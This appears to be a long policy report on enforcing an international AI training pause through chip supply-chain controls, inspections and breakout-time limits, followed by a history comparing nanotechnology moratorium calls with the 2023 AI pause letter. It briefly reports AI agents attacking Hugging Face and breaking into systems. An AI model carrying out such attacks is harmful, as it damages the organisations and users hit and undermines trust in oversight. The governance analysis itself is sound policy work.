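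Under Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It*, an international agency could restrict how fast chips exchange data to help its inspectors tell permitted inference from forbidden training. If the inspectors still could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and the agency would keep checking that they stayed off.

Compute limits could start sooner than the hardwired pause because they need no new type of chip. The AI Futures Project's simplest option, a temporary rule that companies must spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, could also start sooner. But companies could switch back to training just as fast. The hardwired pause would gradually get rid of the chips that make this possible.

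That difference matters more over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the United States and China, points out that if computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster each year, leaving the other less time to respond. In the model, cooperation could last until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much as the paper assumes, and could not start at all if it cost twice as much. The months depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is simple, since a secret run takes half as long with twice as many chips. A hardwired pause would slow this process because the stock of training-capable chips would shrink.

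*AI Breakout Time* proposes making that interval the main term of the agreement, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. Breakout time is how long a country that abandons a deal would need to reach the forbidden goal. To keep breakout time at a year or more for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at the speeds used above, a country could have no more than about 7,900 training-capable chips. The essay blames politics, not the deal's design, for the United States leaving the Iran deal in 2018, but a pause on AI would face similar politics.

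### Finding the chips already sold

Fithian expects most chips to be easy to register because they are expensive and leave long paper trails. An American company that spends $10 million on computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction. Registration should work well for ordinary businesses, but a government that meant to cheat would have no such reason to report its chips, and smugglers avoid leaving records.

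The number of chips a census misses matters less than who has them. If the world had 20 million training-capable chips and inspectors registered 99.5% of them, they would miss 100,000, enough for the 29-day run. Those chips would pose little danger if thousands of owners had a few each, but one government with all of them could train a frontier model.

Smuggling has probably reached that scale already. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington research institute CNAS, warned that the United States had difficulty targeting its AI chip export controls well. The following year, CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* also mentions reports that Chinese companies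 are acquiring restricted chips illegally. The smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers, and a secret project would have to gather and power them, but the figures suggest that a census could miss a dangerous number.

Inspectors who found the chips would still have to establish what the chips were being used for. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists the computing power used in training and inference among the claims one party might want to check about another. Researchers have proposed many tools for this, but Fithian says they will take time to become reliable. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) cites a survey that found most proposals for enforcing limits inside the chip were still policy ideas rather than designs an engineer could build. Ma and Forzani's own design has reduced a chip's performance on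 some AI work by up to 80%, but only in simulation. It was meant to slow down a dangerous model while it runs, so an inspector could not use it to find out whether a chip was being used for training.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for such tools. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, with broad access to the buildings and permission to read messages, code and records of computer use. They could then check details that no chip can detect, such as whether a company was using AI to automate its own research.

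Inspectors would probably catch a large violation at a company they knew about, but they would not help with a secret government site. Companies would also object to showing their code to a foreign rival, since in 2026 they were reluctant to give even METR the access they had promised. Inspectors and inference-only chips would work better together, because inspectors could start almost at once and the new chips would in time leave them less to inspect.

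### Ways the chokepoint could weaken

As training methods improve, a cheater needs fewer chips. The table shows how many chips it would take to repeat the 29-day run after five or ten years of improvement.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after 5 years | Chips after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 13,200 | 1,700 |
| 2-fold | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3-fold | 410 | 2 |

A threefold yearly fall in the chips needed to train a given model is close to the recent rate. If that rate continued for ten years, almost anybody could train a model that takes 100,000 chips today, and the supply chain would no longer be a chokepoint. The rate might not continue under a pause, which would forbid the large experiments in which researchers test many new methods. Even so, a promise of ten years depends heavily on a rate that nobody can predict. A secret project to build models well beyond today's would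 need more chips than the table shows.

*Is a pause enforceable?*, an online post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that any policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which enforcement fails. Restricting research is one way to delay reaching that point. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says governments may have to restrict work on better algorithms, and *The Closing Window* would also restrict work on methods for training across separate sites. Both restrictions would be hard to police, since a new algorithm can start as a few pages of mathematics. This part of AI is much more like nanotechnology, with thousands of researchers and no scarce equipment.

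Developers have made some progress in training models across many sites. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips exchange results about once every 500 steps instead of after every step. The next year the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/1,700 of 10²⁶. Spreading a run over 100 sites would make each site harder to notice, but the developer would still need about 100,000 chips in total. A good register of chips would therefore still help even if data centres were no longer easy to spot.

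China's own chip industry is a slower threat to the chokepoint. China has responded to export controls by building a great deal of cheap power, developing its own AI chips, and using openly available models that need less computing, according to *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that China expects to take ten years to catch up with American chip production. Fithian notes that China can already build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. If the ten-year estimate is right, a hardwired pause that began now would end around the time China stopped needing ASML.

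The United States currently has far more AI computing power than China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the American advantage in installed AI computing at more than ten to one. Epoch AI's 2025 count of large AI computing clusters put it at five to one, with about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China, but the count covered only a fraction of the world's chips. The Carnegie article also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without export controls. The American advantage would then shrink to between 1.2 and 5 times.

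America's large advantage in chips has not produced an equally large lead in models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. During a joint pause, they would have no newer American models to learn from, so a secret Chinese project would have to do more of its own research.

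Controlling chip production would do nothing about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall the copies, and adapting one takes little computing. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over two days on eight chips. A pause could prevent the release of stronger open models, but people could keep altering the existing ones.

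Existing models can also do more with more computing power. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that inference is becoming central to progress in AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, and more inference chips would let people run more such agents. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* accepts that once dangerous systems exist, rules about training become less relevant and governments must regulate inference. Under a hardwired pause, much would therefore depend on who approved the models and how strictly.

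### Training runs and missile silos

When Anthropic asked in June 2026 for the option of a slowdown, it warned that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the proposal as conditional on verification and on laboratories in several countries stopping together. Those conditions rule out a pause if verification cannot work.

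Fithian emphasises how much hardware a cheat would need. He compares secretly training a frontier model to stealing a museum's entire Renaissance collection rather than one painting. The cheat would have to keep more than 100,000 chips busy for months while convincing inspectors that the chips were doing something else.

The two claims are partly about different ways of monitoring. During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count silos, and they could certainly have found a building that drew 140 megawatts. But a silo has only one use, while the chips in a data centre can serve customers one day and train a model the next, and a satellite photograph cannot show which they are doing. Anthropic is right that this makes training harder to detect from outside, though inspectors with access to the chips could notice a great deal, as Fithian says.

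His argument is more convincing for China than for the biggest American companies. He says China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so a secret frontier run there would use a large part of the country's supply. An American company with 2 million chips could train on 100,000 of them, or 5%, and serve customers with the rest. China would therefore have good reason to demand detailed inspections of American data centres. The hardest years would be the early ones, before inference-only chips had replaced the old ones.

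Some people think nuclear inspections show that controlling a chokepoint can work. Continuations, an investor's blog, suggests that countries declare data centres of a gigawatt or more, as they declare nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since that treaty, and attributes most of other countries' restraint to American protection of its allies. Four in more than 50 years is a fairly good record for limiting the spread of a weapon, but even one secret superintelligence might be too many. The comparison is a better argument for using inspectors than for expecting them to succeed.

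### A decision to use the chokepoint

Governments have already used this supply chain to hold back a competitor. The Dutch government requires permits to export ASML's most advanced machines and has never granted one for China. The United States restricts chip exports for the same purpose. These controls have helped preserve the American advantage in computing, but they also give China a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers. The longer the United States and its allies use the chokepoint against China, the less useful it may be for an agreement that includes China.

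China could use chokepoints too. Chip makers need refined rare earths, which the Mint article lists among the materials that come from only a few countries. China refines most of the world's supply and could threaten to cut it off if the United States broke an agreement, so the supply chain gives each side some means of punishing the other for cheating.

Companies in the chip supply chain would lose sales in a pause. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6% on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay. A hardwired pause would still need chips, so it might hurt Nvidia less than investors feared, but the company would have to stop making its most valuable products.

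President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and the Los Angeles Times reported his view that existing laws deal with dangerous technologies. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan, but that it could change quickly if AI-assisted attacks crippled important infrastructure.

Congress could act on another part of the supply chain, the data centres. According to the Washington Free Beacon, a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would outlaw building more AI computing capacity in the United States and restrict related exports. Data centres are easy to find, and the United States could enforce such a ban at home without China's consent. But companies could keep training in existing data centres, and build new ones abroad if they could get the chips there.

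The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement, even though neither country has agreed to slow down. Preparing first makes sense because inference-only chips might take up to four years to develop. If governments wait until an emergency to commission them, a pause will have to begin with chips that can still train AI models.

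## What the refused demands changed anyway

A campaign can fail to win its main demand and still bring about narrower rules, or get officials to discuss a danger they had been dismissing. Both happened after the nanotechnology calls and again after the AI letter of March 2023. It is harder to show that the calls caused these changes, because new research, accidents and memories of older scandals were also pushing governments toward them.

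### The British inquiry

In June 2003 Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, asked the Royal Society (the national academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology for a year. Officially, he wanted to know whether it raised ethical, social or safety issues that existing regulations did not cover. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big business, claimed that he had already announced that it raised none, and that he hoped to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. Jim Thomas, in a statement from ETC Group (2004), also recalled Sainsbury saying in 2003 that the regulations were adequate.

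If Sainsbury expected reassurance, he was disappointed. The working group reported in July 2004, and Physics World quoted its chair, the engineer Ann Dowling, as describing "a gap in the current regulation of nanoparticles". A company could start making a familiar chemical as nanoparticles without having to test it again. Her group wanted British and European law to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, and it wanted companies to avoid releasing them into the environment "as far as possible" until more was known. The group discussed grey goo in an annex and found no reason to worry about it.

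The group considered and rejected a general moratorium, but it recommended that new ingredients in nanoparticle form pass a full safety assessment before anyone sold them, even if regulators had already approved the same substance in larger particles. ETC Group quoted this recommendation and added, "De facto moratorium?" The question was reasonable, because ETC Group had asked in 2002 for a halt to commercial production of new nanomaterials, and compulsory assessment would have held back each new ingredient until it passed. But as ETC Group pointed out, the requirement would not have affected products already in shops.

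One of the working group's recommendations was a full moratorium. Some engineers wanted to clean polluted ground by injecting loose iron nanoparticles into it, and the group advised prohibiting such uses until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. British companies appear to have complied without a law. Later studies of the technique referred to a voluntary moratorium in Britain, while American and Czech engineers went ahead. So one small part of nanotechnology stopped for a time in one country. Few people stood to lose money, since there were other ways to clean up the ground.

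The British government agreed that research was needed but was slow to pay for it. The working group had proposed a dedicated research centre, at £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years, and ministers declined to fund it. They promised a report on what research was needed and later published it, according to CORDIS's *UK government publishes report on the risks of nanoparticles*. In 2007 the government's science advisers found that it had been spending only about £600,000 a year on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. The two academies complained publicly that the government had set no timetable. Between 2006 and 2008 officials asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made, and received about a dozen replies.

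### Safety research and cosmetics

Safety research grew more in the United States. The federal nanotechnology programme reported spending about $35 million on health and environmental risks in 2005 and about $90 million in 2010. This raised their share of its budget from about 3% to just under 5%, less than half of the 10% that Vicki Colvin, the Rice University chemist, had suggested in 2003. The true figures were probably lower, because Congress's auditors found that about 18% of the money for 2006 had gone to projects that were not mainly about risk.

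The clearest change in the law came in European cosmetics. A European Union regulation, adopted in 2009 and applied from July 2013, requires manufacturers to put the word "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanomaterial on the label. For most nanomaterials, they must also notify the European Commission and supply safety data six months before selling the product. Colourants, preservatives and ultraviolet filters need approval in advance. The definition covers only deliberately made materials of 1 to 100 nanometres that do not dissolve or break down easily. It therefore leaves out many harmless products that a limit based on size alone would cover.

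These rules have affected products. In 2016 the EU approved nanoscale titanium dioxide for sunscreens but not for sprays that people might inhale, a distinction the ETC Group had never made in its broad demands. In 2024 the EU banned several nanomaterials from cosmetics, including gold, platinum and copper, because its scientific advisers had found grounds for concern. That was more than 20 years after the ETC Group first asked governments to act, and companies had been selling nanoparticles to consumers for most of that time.

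### How much the campaigners had to do with it

The British inquiry is the strongest case for crediting the campaigners, because of its timing. *The Big Down* appeared in January 2003, Prince Charles ordered copies, and newspapers ran many stories about grey goo that spring. Sainsbury commissioned the inquiry in June, the same month that the ETC Group held a seminar on nanotechnology at the European Parliament. If he really thought the regulations were adequate, he had little reason to order a study except to calm the argument, which is what Corporate Watch accused him of doing.

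A sceptic would reply that the inquiry might have happened a year or two later without the ETC Group, because British ministers were already nervous. Their predecessors had spent years assuring the public that beef from cattle with BSE was safe, then admitted in 1996 that it had probably killed people. Genetically modified crops caused another public backlash soon afterwards. In January 2003, before the grey goo headlines, the government's own advisers on regulation had urged ministers to let the public debate the risks of nanotechnology.

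The group's claim to have caused the growth in research is much weaker. The Rice University centre that Colvin directed had opened in 2001 with federal money, and its findings prompted the first moratorium call, so some of the research came before the campaign. The EU was already rewriting its law for the whole cosmetics industry, which gave members of the European Parliament a chance to add rules on nanomaterials. They cited the lack of safety data. But the British inquiry had recommended listing nanoparticles on labels five years earlier, so if the ETC Group helped bring about the inquiry, it probably had some indirect influence on the labels.

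ETC Group's influence may have come more from its reputation than from its demand for a moratorium. Its campaign against Monsanto's sterile seeds had raised an outcry that led the company to drop the product. Phillips reported Colvin's view that people came to distrust Monsanto because it began with an open dialogue and then shut its critics out. Colvin wanted nanotechnologists to keep talking. Maynard and Dudley's account of how the field came to consult so widely also begins with the fear of another fight like the one over genetically modified crops.

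Alarm had the opposite effect on some people. Richard Smalley, Colvin's colleague, told Phillips that scientists should promote nanotechnology whenever they had the chance. In a published exchange later in 2003 he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." In May 2004 the European Commission called a moratorium severely counterproductive, saying that research might move to places with no rules. But the alarm mostly discredited molecular manufacturing, which Drexler wanted governments to fund. Dowling's group could dismiss grey goo and still take the risks of the powders seriously. There is also little sign that the alarm increased funding, since budgets were already rising steeply before the first call for a moratorium.

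### Governments after the 2023 letter

A week after the Future of Life Institute published its letter, the British government issued a policy paper that proposed no new AI law or regulator. By June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the first world summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. The institutes would test models but could not stop a company from releasing one.

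At least some politicians acted because of the letter. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the EU's AI Act wrote that they found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its core message. They asked for a world summit on AI. Sunak's summit was a separate initiative, but his adviser Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had also argued in a Financial Times essay that April that companies should slow down the race to "God-like AI". In June he became chair of the government taskforce that later turned into the British institute.

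Yet the government had announced that taskforce on 13 March, nine days before the date on the letter. Its main purpose at first was to help Britain build and use AI models, and it moved towards safety over the following months. Ministers were reacting to ChatGPT, which tens of millions of people had tried by then, and to a second statement in May. In that statement, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Sunak explained his policy in October at the Royal Society, which had carried out the nanotechnology inquiry 20 years before. He quoted the May statement, not the letter, and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

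President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 came closer to what the letter had called for. It required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, share the results of safety tests, and report very large computing clusters. The letter had called for tracking both powerful models and large computing clusters. But it was one influence among many, and probably not the largest. The White House had published principles for AI in 2022, and a federal agency had issued guidance on managing AI's risks in January 2023. When Biden's deputy chief of staff described the president's growing concern, he mentioned fake images, cloned voices and a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI.

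President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The next month his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The summit followed the one at Bletchley but no longer had the word "safety" in its title, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week. By then, politicians were using alarm about AI as an argument for building it faster.

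The backlash did not undo everything. The American institute survived, though its new name omits the word "safety". Trump's AI plan set out to remove regulations but still prioritized evaluating models and researching how they work inside, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. The administration disliked the idea of AI safety but still wanted to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Europe's cosmetics rules were better protected from this kind of reversal because they are legislation, which a new leader cannot revoke alone on the first day in office.

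### The accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check its controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee this work. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards.

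The table compares the 2023 letter's main requests with the position in late 2026.

| Requested in March 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A six-month pause in training above GPT-4 | Never happened |
| Shared safety rules, with outside auditors | Six companies have promised to use auditors but have no common method; Illinois requires safety audits |
| Regulators dedicated to AI | The EU has an AI Office; the British and American institutes can test models but not block them |
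| Tracking of powerful systems and large computing clusters | Biden's order required reports; Trump revoked it |
| Public money for safety research | Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute |

The accord was partly a way of avoiding legislation. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that calls for regulation were mounting that month and that the White House went in the other direction. The accord allows only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". Sainsbury's critics had accused him of something similar, but he gave the question to two independent academies,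 whereas Trump gave it to a task force of four senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Crowell & Moring link most of the American measures of 2026 to incidents and new capabilities. The firm thinks Trump ordered voluntary government testing of new models in June because of their cyberattack capabilities. It says that break-ins by AI agents helped prompt a wave of state laws requiring companies to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. California also passed laws that autumn to check the auditors of AI systems. The 2023 letter had proposed similar audits early, but nothing suggests that legislators had gone back to it, so it can't be credited with bringing them about.

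State politicians have given another reason, that Congress has done nothing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said so at a debate in December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His bill would have made AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state senate after the Trump administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The companies' allies in Washington had wanted a moratorium of their own, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

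California offers the clearest example of a refusal that led to a weaker law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and made those developers liable for some disasters. He asked a group of academics for advice instead. They recommended more openness, and a year later he signed a law by the same state senator that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom himself connected the veto to what followed. But the vetoed bill would have allowed training to continue, so this is evidence about demands for strong regulation, not demands for a halt.

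### Whether a large request helps a smaller one

Campaigners sometimes defend an extreme demand by arguing that it makes a moderate one look reasonable. Psychologists have tested this on individuals. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked American students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and about 17% agreed. They asked other students to work with young offenders every week for two years. All of them refused, but half agreed when they were then asked to make the zoo trip instead.

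In a second experiment, only about 10% of students agreed to the smaller request when a different person made it, compared with about 32% of those who had heard no large request. The first result seems to depend on people feeling that they should return a concession made by the person asking. In 2004 the ETC Group asked for a moratorium and Dowling's working group asked for safety assessments, so ministers had no concession to return. Ministers weighing votes and trade are also in a very different position from students deciding whether to go to the zoo.

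In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described political movements with a moderate and a radical wing to about 2,800 people. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, but not when they only had an extreme agenda. The ETC Group and the Future of Life Institute both combined an extreme demand with ordinary tactics, which made no difference in these experiments. So there is little experimental evidence that asking for a halt helps to get audits.

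### What became possible to discuss

On 30 March 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary about an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wanted a worldwide halt and predicted that everyone on Earth would die without one. She laughed and complimented the reporter on his delivery. In September 2026 António Guterres, the departing secretary-general of the United Nations, asked world leaders for "responsible pacing" in his last speech to them. That week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to a statement for the Future of Life Institute (Aguirre, 2026).

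The July attack on Hugging Face explains much of this change. A UN-backed scientific panel cited the attack that week when warning that safeguards were "unravelling". But a politician who wanted to respond by slowing AI down already had the idea, a body of writing about it and some supporters to draw on. That may be the letter's most lasting effect, though also the hardest to measure. The nanotechnology calls had no such second chance, because no nanotechnology accident on that scale followed them.

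The range of acceptable ideas has grown less than the word "pacing" might suggest. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the same UN meeting, and Amodei, who did more than anyone to popularise pacing, still calls a pause undesirable. Aguirre's institute now asks governments for licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. Its 2023 demand was broader and covered every system more powerful than GPT-4.

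American voters have gone further than most politicians in restricting data centres. In November 2026 they approved more than 40 ballot measures to do so, and Michigan elected a congressman, William Lawrence, who had campaigned against a local data centre and called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress. The ballot measures are probably the closest opponents of AI have come to winning an enforced halt, though many who voted for them may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills.
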